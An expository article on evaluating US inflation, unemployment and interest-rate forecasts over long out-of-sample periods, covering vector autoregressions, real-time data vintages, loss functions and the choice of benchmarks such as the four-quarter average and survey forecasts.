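# Evaluating Point and Density Forecasts of US Inflation, Unemployment and Interest Rates over Long Out-of-Sample Periods

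## What is being forecast and how the comparison is set up

Forecast evaluation is the branch of econometrics that compares predictions with what later happened. In macroeconomics, a researcher usually picks a past date, estimates a statistical model on the data up to that date, predicts the quarters that follow, and measures how far the predictions were from the outcomes. The researcher then moves the date forward and repeats the exercise, often across several decades. Central banks need such forecasts to set policy. Economists also run the exercise on models that nobody intends to forecast with, because they reason that a better model of the economy ought to predict it better.

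Many of these comparisons use the same three US variables: inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate. Quarterly data for all three go back to 1948, so there is enough data to estimate a model and test it over a long period.

### The three series

Inflation is the rate at which the general level of prices rises, and researchers must first choose a price index to measure it. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Structural Change* (D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone, 2009) uses the GDP deflator, which covers the prices of everything the country produces. *Evolving Post-World War II U.S. Inflation Dynamics* (Cogley and Sargent, 2002) uses the consumer price index (CPI), which covers what urban households buy. *More on VARs* (Whelan, 2025), a set of lecture notes, uses the deflator for personal consumption in the same three-variable system. A jump in the price of imported oil enters the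 CPI directly but the GDP deflator only indirectly, so inflation may behave differently in studies that use different indexes.

Whatever the index, the usual transformation is

$$\pi_t = 400 \ln(P_t / P_{t-1}),$$

where $P_t$ is the price index in quarter $t$. The logarithm of the ratio is close to the proportional change over the quarter; the factor 400 turns it into a percentage and puts it at an annual rate. If the index rises from 100 to 101 in one quarter, $\pi_t$ is 3.98 percent.

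The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is out of work and looking for a job. It is published monthly, so quarterly studies have to convert it to quarterly values. Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, average the three months, while D'Agostino and colleagues take the middle month. For the interest rate, some researchers use the yield on three-month Treasury bills, which is what the US government pays to borrow for three months. Others use the federal funds rate, the overnight rate between banks that the Federal Reserve steers.

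Some studies transform the series further. Cogley and Sargent replace the unemployment rate $u$ with its logit, $\ln(u/(1-u))$, because the normally distributed errors in their model could otherwise push the rate below 0 or above 1. They also subtract inflation from the interest rate. *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Clark 2009) adds output growth as a fourth variable to forecast and measures the other three as deviations from slow-moving trends. The trend for unemployment moves 2 percent of the way towards the latest figure each quarter, and the trend for inflation and the interest rate is a survey measure of long-run inflation expectations.

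A forecast of unemployment or the interest rate eight quarters ahead refers to the level in that quarter. For inflation, D'Agostino and colleagues, like Stock and Watson, forecast the average rate over all $h$ quarters, $(400/h)\ln(P_{t+h}/P_t)$. Clark's two-year-ahead inflation forecast covers only the second year. Inflation errors from these studies are therefore not directly comparable, even where the tables use the same label.

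Inflation, unemployment and the interest rate are forecast together because economic theory links each to the others. The Phillips curve relates inflation to unemployment: when few people are out of work, prices tend to rise faster. The Taylor rule relates the interest rate to both. In Stock and Watson's version, the Federal Reserve raises its rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation above target and cuts it by 1.25 points for each point of unemployment above target, with adjustments for past values. The interest rate in turn affects spending, and so jobs and prices. Together the three series give a rudimentary account of the economy and the policy that responds to it, and they are few enough to model with the available quarterly data. In 2001 Stock and Watson described small systems of this kind as a benchmark for judging new forecasting methods, but warned that they are often unstable.

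### The model: a vector autoregression

The workhorse for this trio is the vector autoregression, or VAR, which the economist Christopher Sims proposed in 1980, after the inflation and recessions of the 1970s had damaged confidence in the large models of the time. A VAR predicts each variable from its own past and the past of the others. With one lag, meaning one quarter of past data, the equation for inflation is

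$$\pi_t = a + b\,\pi_{t-1} + c\,u_{t-1} + d\,R_{t-1} + e_t.$$

Here $\pi$ is inflation, $u$ is unemployment and $R$ is the interest rate. The researcher estimates the coefficients $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ from past data, usually by least squares, and $e_t$ is the part of this quarter's inflation that the equation does not predict from last quarter's figures. Unemployment and the interest rate have equations of the same form with their own coefficients.

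Suppose, using made-up values, that $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.8$, $c = -0.2$ and $d = 0.1$, and that inflation is now 3 percent, unemployment 5 percent and the interest rate 4 percent. The forecast for next quarter's inflation is 0.5 + 2.4 − 1.0 + 0.4, or 2.3 percent. To forecast two quarters ahead, the researcher uses all three equations to forecast next quarter's values, then applies the equations again to those forecasts. Repeating this step gives forecasts for any number of quarters ahead.

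The 2.3 percent is a point forecast, a single number predicted for a future value. A density forecast is a full probability distribution over the possible future values, which gives, for example, the chance that inflation will exceed 4 percent. The fan charts that some central banks publish, with bands that widen around a central projection, are density forecasts. The simplest way to get a density forecast from a VAR is to simulate it many times, drawing random values of $e_t$ at each step, and collect the resulting paths. But drawing only the future shocks makes the distribution too narrow, because the coefficients are also uncertain. Cogley and Sargent allow for four sources of uncertainty: the current values of the coefficients, the variances of the shocks and of the coefficient changes, the future changes in the coefficients, and the future shocks.

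A VAR with three variables and one lag has 12 coefficients, but one with nine variables and four lags has 333, as Stock and Watson point out, which is too many to estimate precisely from the quarterly data. Bayesian methods address this by combining the data with a prior, which specifies in advance which coefficient values are plausible. Litterman (1986), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, centres the prior on the forecast that each variable will stay where it is apart from a constant drift. The coefficient on a variable's own last value starts at one, and all other lag coefficients start at zero. The prior holds coefficients on older data more tightly to their starting values, and coefficients on other variables more tightly still. The estimates move away from these values only as far as the data support, which statisticians call shrinkage towards the prior.

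Shrinkage leaves the coefficients constant over time. Yet the economy of 1965 differed from that of 1995, and a model may need to allow for that. In a time-varying-parameter VAR each coefficient $\theta$ drifts from quarter to quarter,

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \omega_t,$$

where $\omega_t$ is a small random step. How small is largely the researcher's decision. Cogley and Sargent begin with steps whose standard deviation is 1 percent of the initial uncertainty about the coefficient, and D'Agostino and colleagues also keep to a conservative setting. Both teams throw out simulated coefficients that would send the variables off without limit, since such explosive paths can ruin a forecast three years out. They part ways over the future. Cogley and Sargent let the coefficients go on drifting in their simulated paths, while D'Agostino and colleagues hold them at their latest values.

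Stochastic volatility lets the size of the shocks change over time. The logarithm of the standard deviation of $e_t$ takes its own random steps, so the model allows for both quiet and turbulent periods. This matters most for density forecasts. Clark gives the example of a model with constant volatility estimated on 1960–2006, which would average the turbulent 1970s with the calm years that followed. Its distribution for growth in 2007 would probably be far too wide. The same model estimated on 1985–2008 would probably give too narrow a distribution for 2009. Cogley and Sargent's 2002 model has drifting coefficients but no stochastic volatility, while D'Agostino and colleagues use both.

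Recent comparisons also include pretrained neural networks, but Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, still call the VAR the natural starting point for small systems.

### One origin after another

The forecast origin is the date when a forecaster makes a forecast, and the horizon is the time from that date to the quarter being forecast. The study by D'Agostino and colleagues gives an example of how the two are used together.

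Their first forecast origin is the fourth quarter of 1969. They estimate a three-variable model with two lags on the 88 quarters of data from the first quarter of 1948 to that date. They then forecast each variable for each of the next 12 quarters, from the first quarter of 1970 to the last quarter of 1972, which gives 36 forecasts. Next they move forward one quarter, estimate the model again with the new data included, and forecast the 12 quarters from the second quarter of 1970 to the first quarter of 1973. They repeat this every quarter to the end of 2007, using only the figures that statistical agencies had published by each origin. They use the same origins for every competing model, and compare forecasts with outcomes only after storing all the forecasts.

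The evaluation window, the period the comparison covers, runs from 1970 to 2007. Results from 1985 onward are also reported separately.

A researcher who re-estimates at every origin must choose how much past data to use. Under expanding estimation, which econometricians often call recursive, the researcher uses everything since the start of the data, so the sample grows by a quarter each time. Under rolling estimation, the sample keeps a fixed length and drops its oldest quarter whenever it gains a new one. At the end of 1999, expanding estimation in the set-up just described would use 208 quarters. The ten-year rolling window that D'Agostino and colleagues apply to their constant-coefficient models would use only 40 quarters to estimate seven coefficients per equation. The short window discards old data that may no longer describe the economy, but it makes the estimates much noisier. Clark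 uses a rolling window of 80 quarters.

West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, also describe the fixed scheme, in which the researcher estimates the coefficients only once, at the first origin. Chen and Wang use an intermediate schedule with monthly data. They re-estimate their models each December and keep the coefficients for the next 12 origins, updating the model inputs as new observations arrive.

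### Why the test uses new data, and plenty of it

A model with more coefficients will fit the whole record better even if the extra coefficients capture no real relationship. Each one gives least squares another way to match chance features of the sample, which will not recur. Estimating each model once on the whole record and comparing fit would be much simpler, but it would favor larger models.

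Litterman uses artificial data to show how adding variables can make estimates worse. He generates a variable that depends on six others, each less important than the one before, and estimates equations that include only the first, the first two, and so on up to all six, repeating this 3,000 times for each setting. With 13 observations and a lot of noise, the mean squared error of the coefficients, counting omitted ones as zero, is 0.90 for the equation with one variable and 4.23 for the equation with all six, although all six belong there. With 31 observations and very little noise, the order reverses and the full equation is by far the best. Whether a richer model forecasts better therefore depends on how much information the data contain about its coefficients, which the fit within the sample does not show.

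Testing on later data reveals overfitting, at least in part, because a model that has fitted noise will carry that noise into its forecasts and make them less accurate. D'Agostino and colleagues give this as the reason for testing flexible models this way even when forecasting is not the final aim. They also use these tests to check choices that the data do not settle, such as how fast coefficients may drift. Not all econometricians agree that this is the best way to choose between models, and Francis Diebold, who helped devise the standard test for comparing forecasts, is among the critics.

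An out-of-sample test loses its protection if the researcher tunes the model on the test quarters. Litterman tried several strengths of shrinkage on forecasts for 1971–1975 and noted that nobody could have known the best one in advance. He therefore tested the chosen setting on a second period, starting in 1976, whose data he had kept out of the first experiment. Chen and Wang similarly choose their settings using forecasts whose outcomes were known by the end of 2019, then score them on 2020–2024.

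Each quarter added to the evaluation window shortens the first estimation sample by a quarter. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, note that a longer evaluation window gives more information about accuracy, while a longer estimation sample gives better coefficients and probably better forecasts. They add that the literature offers little guidance on where to split the data. Researchers forecasting US inflation, unemployment and interest rates have good reasons to prefer a long window, because the number of quarters overstates how much evidence a sample contains. Litterman observes that macroeconomic forecasters are really trying to predict the business cycle, and the record contains few cycles. The United States had six recessions between 1970 and the autumn of 2007, only two of them after 1985. Changes in how the Federal Reserve conducts policy and lasting breaks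 in the behaviour of the series are rarer still, so a model can do well for fifteen years simply because no such change occurred.

Longer horizons further reduce the amount of independent evidence. The 12-quarter forecasts from the first and second quarters of 1973 have 11 quarters in common, and both cover the oil shock at the end of that year, so their errors tend to be correlated. An evaluation window from 1970 to 2007 contains 152 quarters and up to 141 such forecasts for each variable, but only 12 non-overlapping three-year periods.

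## Using only the data a forecaster had at the time

Restricting a model to figures already published, as D'Agostino and colleagues do, matters because statistical agencies revise their figures after first publishing them. On 28 April 2022 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, reported that real GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 1.4 percent in the first quarter. It revised the figure to 1.5 percent on 26 May and to 1.6 percent on 29 June (Agyekum and Obese, *Forecasting in the Fog*, 2026). Revisions can even change the sign. The first report on September 2017, a month with two hurricanes, showed employment falling by 33,000, but later releases showed it rising by as much as 38,000 (The FRED Blog, *What can ALFRED do for you?*).

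A vintage is a data series as it stood on a given date. A researcher who tests a model on the May 2022 vintage but includes the June figure gives the model information that nobody had at the time.

### Three designs

The strictest way to judge past forecasting is to use forecasts people made at the time, because these cannot contain later information. The main US archive is the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, a quarterly poll of economists that the bank took over in 1990. Federal Reserve staff also prepare projections before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates, and these are released after five years in the *Greenbook (FED)* data sets. But the archives contain only the forecasts people happened to make, which mix statistical models with personal judgement. They cannot be used to test how a model invented in 2005 would have done in 1985.

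In a real-time simulation, the researcher takes the data vintage that existed at each forecast origin, estimates the model on it and computes the forecast. Some hindsight remains because the researcher designs the model today. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, note a small example in their own test, which runs from 1999 to 2024. They decided how to transform each series using choices that other researchers had made with the full revised data.

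Pseudo-out-of-sample simulation uses today's data, cut off at each forecast origin. It is the easiest design to run because it needs no archive of data vintages. However, it includes revised values that forecasters did not have, and it usually treats the latest quarter's data as known before any agency had reported them. Pretrained models can also learn from revised values during training, which Carriero and colleagues count as a form of data leakage.

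### Where the vintages come from

Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built the Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, which stores complete snapshots of the major US series. Each quarterly vintage contains the data available around the middle of that quarter. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* describes how they built it and gives an example in which revisions change forecasts. The bank also offers separate files with only the first, second and third releases. The data set has few CPI vintages, which is one reason long real-time studies tend to forecast the GDP deflator instead.

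The St. Louis Fed runs ALFRED, short for Archival Federal Reserve Economic Data, which attaches to every figure the dates between which it was the current one. A user can pick any past date and see the series as it stood then. In formal terms, the value for period $t$ as of date $\tau$ is

$$y_t^{\text{as of }\tau} = y_t^{(v)}, \quad \text{where } v \text{ is the latest vintage released on or before } \tau.$$

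The latest available estimate of GDP growth in the first quarter of 2022 was −1.4 percent on 15 May, −1.5 percent on 15 June and −1.6 percent on 15 July. A pseudo-out-of-sample study sets the vintage date $\tau$ to today for every observation.

The St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* pages provide ready-made panels for work with many variables. FRED-MD covers more than a hundred monthly series, in monthly vintages since August 1999. FRED-QD, its quarterly counterpart, has vintages only since May 2018, so its record is too short for a long test.

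Even with the right vintage, a forecaster has to choose which versions of past data to use for estimation. In the vintage of May 2022, the GDP figure for 2015 had been through years of revisions, while the figure for early 2022 was a first estimate. If a model is estimated on the whole vintage, its coefficients are estimated mostly from heavily revised figures and then applied to a first estimate. Clark estimates on whole vintages. Agyekum and Obese instead build their predictors from each month's data as they stood when that month's CPI was first released. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger, cited in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026), showed that this choice can affect accuracy.

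Combining data vintages can also cause errors, because agencies periodically reset the reference year of an index. Suppose a price index was 120 a year ago, and the agency has since rescaled it so that the same month is 100 and the latest month is 103. Prices have risen 3 percent, but dividing 103 by the old figure of 120 gives a fall of 14 percent. Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, avoids this error by putting all vintages on one base.

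### The publication lag

The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP and prices about a month after the quarter ends. A forecaster in mid-February 2008 therefore had national accounts data up to the last quarter of 2007. A VAR that predicts one quarter beyond its data would predict the first quarter of 2008, which was already half over. Clark's "one-quarter-ahead" forecasts are also for the current quarter, because the vintage of quarter $t$ contains data up to $t-1$, and the "two-quarter-ahead" forecasts are for the next quarter. *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Stark, 2010) labels the current quarter horizon 0, so its horizon 0 corresponds to Clark's horizon 1.

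Forecasters who wait until mid-quarter also have some monthly data for that quarter. When members of the survey panel submit their first-quarter forecasts, they generally know January's unemployment rate and interest rates, but not January's CPI. For 1985–2007, Stark compared the survey's forecasts of current-quarter unemployment with those of an autoregression, a model that predicts a variable from its own past. The survey's root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, was 40 percent lower. When he gave the autoregression recent monthly figures, including the first month of the quarter, the gap shrank to 15 percent. Much of the survey's apparent skill came from having later data, so a fair comparison has to give each forecaster the same information.

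Monthly series are released with different lags, so the sample has an uneven end, which forecasters call the ragged edge. Carriero and colleagues carry the last available value forward for series that lag by two months and drop those that lag by three months or more. Pfarrhofer draws the missing values as part of estimating the model, so the density forecasts include the uncertainty about them.

### What counts as the outcome

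A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so when agencies have revised a quarter's data several times, the error depends on which figure is used as the outcome. The latest figure is the best available estimate of what happened, but Clark argues against using it because the definitions have changed. In the 1980s the headline measure of output was fixed-weight GNP, and now it is chain-weighted GDP, which lets the weights of different goods shift over time. Forecasters in 1985 could not have foreseen that change. The price indexes changed too. The Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files* for its survey list a GNP deflator before 1992, a GDP deflator from 1992 to 1995 and a chain-weighted index since. An error measured against today's figure therefore includes the effects of these redefinitions as well as the forecaster's mistakes.

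There is a case for judging forecasts against an early release of the data, but the first release is incomplete, so Clark uses the second available estimate. Carriero and colleagues take the outcome from the vintage published about six months after the target month. Pfarrhofer uses the final vintage, as do Agyekum and Obese.

Stark shows how much the measured errors depend on which version of the outcome is used. He scored the same survey forecasts, made from 1985 to 2007, against five versions. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points, for quarterly growth and inflation at annual rates.

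| Outcome used by Stark | GDP growth, current quarter | GDP price inflation, current quarter | GDP price inflation, four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial release | 1.40 | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| One quarter later | 1.68 | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| Five quarters later | 1.84 | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| Nine quarters later | 1.87 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| Figure as of mid-2010 | 1.92 | 0.83 | 1.16 |

The survey's error for GDP growth is 37 percent larger when measured against the 2010 figures than against the first release, while its error for current-quarter inflation hardly changes. For inflation, the survey's error is about 18 to 22 percent lower than an autoregression's under every version of the outcome, but for current-quarter GDP growth its advantage falls from 19 to 9 percent.

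Choosing which published figure to treat as the outcome is a smaller problem for these three variables than for output. Interest rates come from markets and need no revision. Unemployment is revised little. The St. Louis Fed's *Terms of Use* for ALFRED give the example of January 1990, when the rate was first reported as 5.3 percent and then raised to 5.4 percent six years later. Clark uses current data for both interest rates and unemployment. Only inflation requires careful thought about the outcome, and even its revisions may be slight. Agyekum and Obese find that the difference between the first and latest figures for 12-month CPI inflation since 2000 has a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points and has never exceeded 0.36.

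### Whether the design changes the ranking

Researchers mostly want to know which model forecasts best, so it matters whether a pseudo-out-of-sample test would pick the same model as a real-time one. Pfarrhofer ran both tests for CPI inflation, the unemployment rate and the federal funds rate, using about 240 monthly vintages up to January 2019. The twelve models are VARs with stochastic volatility. They have 3, 6 or 11 variables, constant or drifting coefficients, and either include or omit five factors summarizing a larger panel. Pfarrhofer scored the forecasts from both tests against the final vintage.

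For each month, Pfarrhofer ranked the models by their accuracy so far and used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and a $\tau$ of 0.3 means that about 65 percent of them have the same order in both rankings. The Great Recession in the table is the 2007–2009 recession.

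| Horizon and forecast | Federal funds rate | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, point | Near 0 until the Great Recession, then high | Near 0 until the Great Recession, then fairly high | Near 0 until the Great Recession, then higher |
| One month, density | Close to 1 for most of the period | Close to 1 for most of the period | Near 0 until the Great Recession, later about 0.3 |
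| One quarter, point | High, with a dip just after the Great Recession | Stable and strongly positive | Between 0 and 0.8, then 0 after the Great Recession |
| One quarter, density | High throughout | High early, 0 in the Great Recession, then positive | Between 0 and 0.8, high in the Great Recession |
| One year, point | Close to 1 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| One year, density | Mostly close to 1, but about 0.5 for long spells before 2010 | Mostly close to 1, but about 0.5 for long spells before 2010 | Mostly close to 1 |

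Agreement is best at one year and worst for unemployment at short horizons. Unemployment is barely revised, so data revisions cannot explain much of the poor agreement there. The missing latest month probably explains more. Pfarrhofer finds that, after 1998, the differences between vintages and final data come mainly from the values the model had to fill in, and that these values were least accurate in recessions. A missing month also matters much less when forecasting a year ahead than when forecasting next month.

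When several models forecast almost equally well, tiny differences can reorder them, especially in the early years, when each ranking rests on few forecasts. A low $\tau$ therefore does not show that choosing the wrong design would lead to much worse forecasts. At one month and one quarter ahead, every US model had a worse joint density score with real-time data than in the pseudo-out-of-sample design, but at one year some had a better one. Pfarrhofer also ran the comparison for the euro area, where data arrive later and less regularly, and found that the rankings sometimes reversed. For one-month-ahead density forecasts, the small constant-coefficient model came first in the pseudo-out-of-sample test and second to last in the real-time one.

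Agyekum and Obese reach a milder conclusion for US inflation. They compare eight models, from a simple no-change forecast to machine-learning methods, on just over 200 monthly forecasts per horizon since 2007. They train each model once on real-time predictors and once on revised ones, and find no statistically reliable difference between the two versions of any model, apart from one result that they dismiss as a numerical fault. The models that use only inflation and unemployment have almost identical errors with both kinds of data. For example, the root mean squared error of a Phillips curve at three months is 0.839 with either.

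The gap in error between real-time and revised data is larger for models with more predictors. An ordinary linear regression on nine predictors, including GDP growth and inflation in the consumption deflator, has an error of 2.17 at 12 months with real-time data and 1.78 with revised data. This 22 percent difference is not statistically significant, though a test on some 200 overlapping forecasts is weak. The real-time predictors may also be faulty. Agyekum and Obese report revisions to 12-month inflation in the consumption deflator of up to 11 percentage points, more than the highest rate of that measure in the whole period. Revisions that large are probably errors from mixing index levels with different reference years, so the gap for this regression is poor evidence of how much accuracy a forecaster loses by using real-time data.

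## Measuring point forecasts against simple benchmarks

In symbols, the error of a forecast made in quarter $t$ for quarter $t+h$ is

$$e_{t+h} = y_{t+h} - \hat{y}_{t+h|t},$$

where $y_{t+h}$ is the outcome and $\hat{y}_{t+h|t}$ the forecast, so the error is positive when the forecast was too low. A loss function turns the error into a penalty. Most studies use either squared loss, $e^2$, or absolute loss, $|e|$, and the choice determines how much large misses matter. Under squared loss, one error of 4 percentage points costs as much as sixteen errors of 1 point. Under absolute loss it costs as much as four.

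Averaging over the $N$ forecasts in the evaluation window gives the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) and the mean absolute error (MAE):

$$\text{MSFE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum e_{t+h}^2, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum |e_{t+h}|.$$

The square root of the MSFE is the root mean squared error (RMSE) already met in Stark's results, which is in percentage points.

A model's forecast error means little alone, because inflation was far harder to predict in 1974 than in 1996. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a simple benchmark over the same quarters. If a model has a mean squared forecast error (MSFE) of 1.2 and the benchmark has 1.5, the relative MSFE is 1.2/1.5 = 0.80. The root mean squared errors (RMSEs) of the same forecasts are 1.10 and 1.22, and their ratio is 0.89, which is the square root of 0.80. The same forecasts therefore show a 20 percent improvement in MSFE but an 11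 percent improvement in RMSE. Stock and Watson have used both ratios. *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (2007) tabulates ratios of MSFEs, while *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts* (2008) tabulates ratios of RMSEs.

### Which number to forecast

The loss function also determines which point forecast is best. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80 percent chance that inflation will be 2 percent next year and a 20 percent chance that it will be 7 percent. The mean of this distribution is 3 percent and the median is 2 percent. Forecasting the mean gives an expected squared loss of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4, against 5 for the median. Under absolute loss the median is the better forecast, with an expected loss of 1.0 against 1.6 for the mean.

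This holds for any distribution. For a forecast $f$, expected squared loss is

$$E(y-f)^2 = \text{Var}(y) + (E(y)-f)^2.$$

Expected squared loss is the variance of the outcome plus the squared difference between the mean and the forecast $f$. The forecaster can't control the variance, so the best forecast is the mean, which makes the second term zero. For absolute loss, raising $f$ slightly reduces the loss if the outcome is above $f$ and increases it by the same amount if the outcome is below. Expected loss is therefore lowest at the median, where the two cases are equally likely. The mean and median coincide when the distribution is symmetric, but the choice between them matters when the risks are lopsided, as they are when an oil shock might push inflation up.

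The MSFE can also be split into two parts using the errors themselves:

$$\text{MSFE} = \bar{e}^{\,2} + \frac{1}{N}\sum (e_{t+h}-\bar{e})^2.$$

The average error $\bar{e}$ is the bias, and the second term is the variance of the errors around it. A forecaster can remove a known, steady bias by adding a constant, but variance is harder to reduce.

Over a long window, splitting the MSFE into squared bias and variance can hide biases that change sign. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, plots two-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts from Federal Reserve staff and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Both were too low between 1970 and 1980, and then too high for two decades. In a made-up example with errors of +1.5 points throughout the first ten years and −0.75 points throughout the next twenty, the average error is zero, so the formula attributes the whole MSFE of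 1.125 to variance, even though the error within each period is entirely bias.

### The usual benchmarks

The simplest benchmark is the no-change forecast,

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = y_t,$$

which suits unemployment and interest rates because their levels usually move slowly. Inflation is noisier from quarter to quarter, so a single reading is a poor guide to the coming year. Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, instead forecast that inflation over the next four quarters will equal inflation over the last four:

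$$\hat{\pi}^{4}_{t+4|t} = \tfrac{1}{4}(\pi_t + \pi_{t-1} + \pi_{t-2} + \pi_{t-3}).$$

If the last four quarterly inflation rates were 2, 5, 1 and 4 percent, the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast, which averages them, is 3 percent, while the no-change forecast, which repeats the latest rate, is 4 percent. Economists have called both "naive" and "random walk" forecasts, so a reader has to check which one a study uses.

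Another common benchmark is an autoregression with only a few lags. In Stock and Watson's version,

$$\pi^{h}_{t+h} - \pi_t = \mu + \alpha_1 \Delta\pi_t + \dots + \alpha_r \Delta\pi_{t-r+1} + v_{t+h},$$

where $\pi^h_{t+h}$ is average inflation over the next $h$ quarters and $\Delta\pi_t$ is the latest quarterly change. The Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra coefficients, picks the number of lags $r$. This is a direct forecast, because the equation predicts the $h$-quarter average in one step. The alternative is to estimate a one-quarter equation and iterate it, as with the VAR described earlier. Stock and Watson found no consistent winner between the two methods.

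Researchers also use survey forecasts as a benchmark, taking the median answer of a panel rather than computing a forecast from a formula. Because panelists also draw on judgement and news, surveys are the hardest of the usual benchmarks to beat.

### Atkeson and Ohanian's challenge

The Atkeson–Ohanian forecast became famous because it predicted inflation about as well as or better than the standard models of the 1990s. Those models were versions of the Phillips curve built around the NAIRU, the unemployment rate at which inflation stays steady. In them, inflation rises when unemployment is below the NAIRU and falls when it is above. Atkeson and Ohanian tested three versions on 1984–1999: a textbook equation, one with lags of unemployment and inflation, and one that used an index of 85 indicators of economic activity. They varied the price index and the number of lags, which gave 264 specifications.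 According to Stock and Watson's 2008 survey, the RMSE of these models relative to the four-quarter average, which needs no estimation, ranged from 0.99 to 1.94.

*The Magic's Gone* (Clement, 2001), an account for the Minneapolis Fed, puts the gap for the textbook Phillips curve at 88 percent. Atkeson and Ohanian also tested the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts for 1984–1996 and found that their error was 1.01 times that of the four-quarter average. They concluded that economists should stop looking for a better forecasting model based on the Phillips curve.

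That conclusion was too strong to rest on fifteen unusually calm years. Stock and Watson's 2007 paper covers the same kind of model over a longer period, using revised data and an expanding estimation window. The table below shows its results for GDP price inflation over the next four quarters. The paper reports the relative MSFEs and the autoregression's RMSE, from which the other RMSEs can be calculated.

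| Forecast | Relative MSFE, 1970–1983 | RMSE, 1970–1983 | Relative MSFE, 1984–2004 | RMSE, 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Four-quarter average | 1.06 | 1.95 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 0.88 | 1.77 | 1.48 | 0.75 |

Before 1984 the Phillips curve was the most accurate of the three and the four-quarter average the least accurate. Afterwards the order reversed because the behaviour of inflation had changed. The average also does well only at longer horizons. Its MSFE for inflation one quarter ahead was 22 percent above the autoregression's in 1984–2004 and 95 percent above it in 1970–1983.

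The RMSE columns show why relative MSFEs should be reported with the benchmark's own error. The Phillips curve's relative MSFE rose from 0.88 before 1984 to 1.48 afterwards, even though its RMSE fell by more than half, from 1.77 to 0.75 points. The ratio rose because the autoregression's error fell even faster. In percentage points, the Phillips curve's earlier lead of 0.12 was about the same size as its later deficit of 0.13. The deficit looks much larger as a ratio because the benchmark's error had become so small.

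### How the benchmark decides the verdict

The same forecasts can win or lose depending on what a researcher divides by. One of the models that Stock and Watson tested in 2007 treats inflation as a slow-moving trend plus noise that lasts one quarter. Its forecast at every horizon is a weighted average of all past inflation,

$$\hat{\pi}_{t+h|t} = (1-\theta)(\pi_t + \theta\pi_{t-1} + \theta^2\pi_{t-2} + \dots),$$

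where the model estimates $\theta$ from the data. A $\theta$ of 0.65, for instance, puts weights of 0.35, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.10 on the last four quarters. Econometricians call it an integrated moving-average model. The following table shows its results for core consumer inflation, which leaves out food and energy, over the next four quarters. The last row is the ratio of the two rows above it.

| Relative MSFE | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
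|---|---|---|
| Moving-average model against the autoregression | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Four-quarter average against the autoregression | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Moving-average model against the four-quarter average | 0.78 | 1.25 |

The model beats the autoregression by 11 percent in both periods, so a researcher who used only this benchmark would call it reliably better. It beats the four-quarter average by 22 percent in the first period but loses to it by 25 percent in the second. The model's forecasts are the same in the first and last rows. A researcher in 2004 who used the autoregression as the benchmark could have recommended the model, although averaging the last four quarterly rates would have been more accurate.

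Some published disagreements have arisen from the choice of benchmark. Stock and Watson reported in 1999 that an index of economic activity improved inflation forecasts relative to an autoregression in both 1970–1983 and 1984–1996. Atkeson and Ohanian found two years later that a similar index forecast less accurately than the four-quarter average. Both results can be true because the benchmarks differ. In their 2008 survey, Stock and Watson give more recent examples, including a model by Inoue and Kilian whose RMSE was 0.80 of an autoregression's over 1983–2003. They warn that a good ratio can come from "a large denominator, not a small numerator", and attribute this one partly to the weak benchmark and partly to the inclusion of 1983.

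Stock and Watson proposed a stronger benchmark, the trend-plus-noise model with stochastic volatility, which changes the weights on past inflation as the relative size of trend and noise shocks changes. It lost only 4 of 82 comparisons with other models that used only past inflation to forecast the CPI. It is still not a neutral benchmark, because Stock and Watson chose its one fixed parameter with knowledge of the data, a choice the four-quarter average does not require.

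### Surveys as a benchmark

Surveys of forecasters have often predicted inflation more accurately than models. Ang, Bekaert and Wei compared surveys with time-series models, Phillips curves and models based on bond yields at different maturities. For 1985–2002, the surveys nearly always beat the best model that used only past inflation. Ang, Bekaert and Wei suggest that professional forecasters may notice structural change before regression estimates reflect it. In *Forecasting Inflation*, Faust and Wright (2013) ran a larger comparison and also found that surveys outperformed models, "often by a wide margin".

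Faust and Wright found, however, that a very simple rule was about as good as the survey. The rule starts from the survey's estimate of inflation in the current quarter and moves smoothly to the survey's long-run forecast. The survey's forecasts for the quarters in between therefore add little to its estimates of current and long-run inflation.

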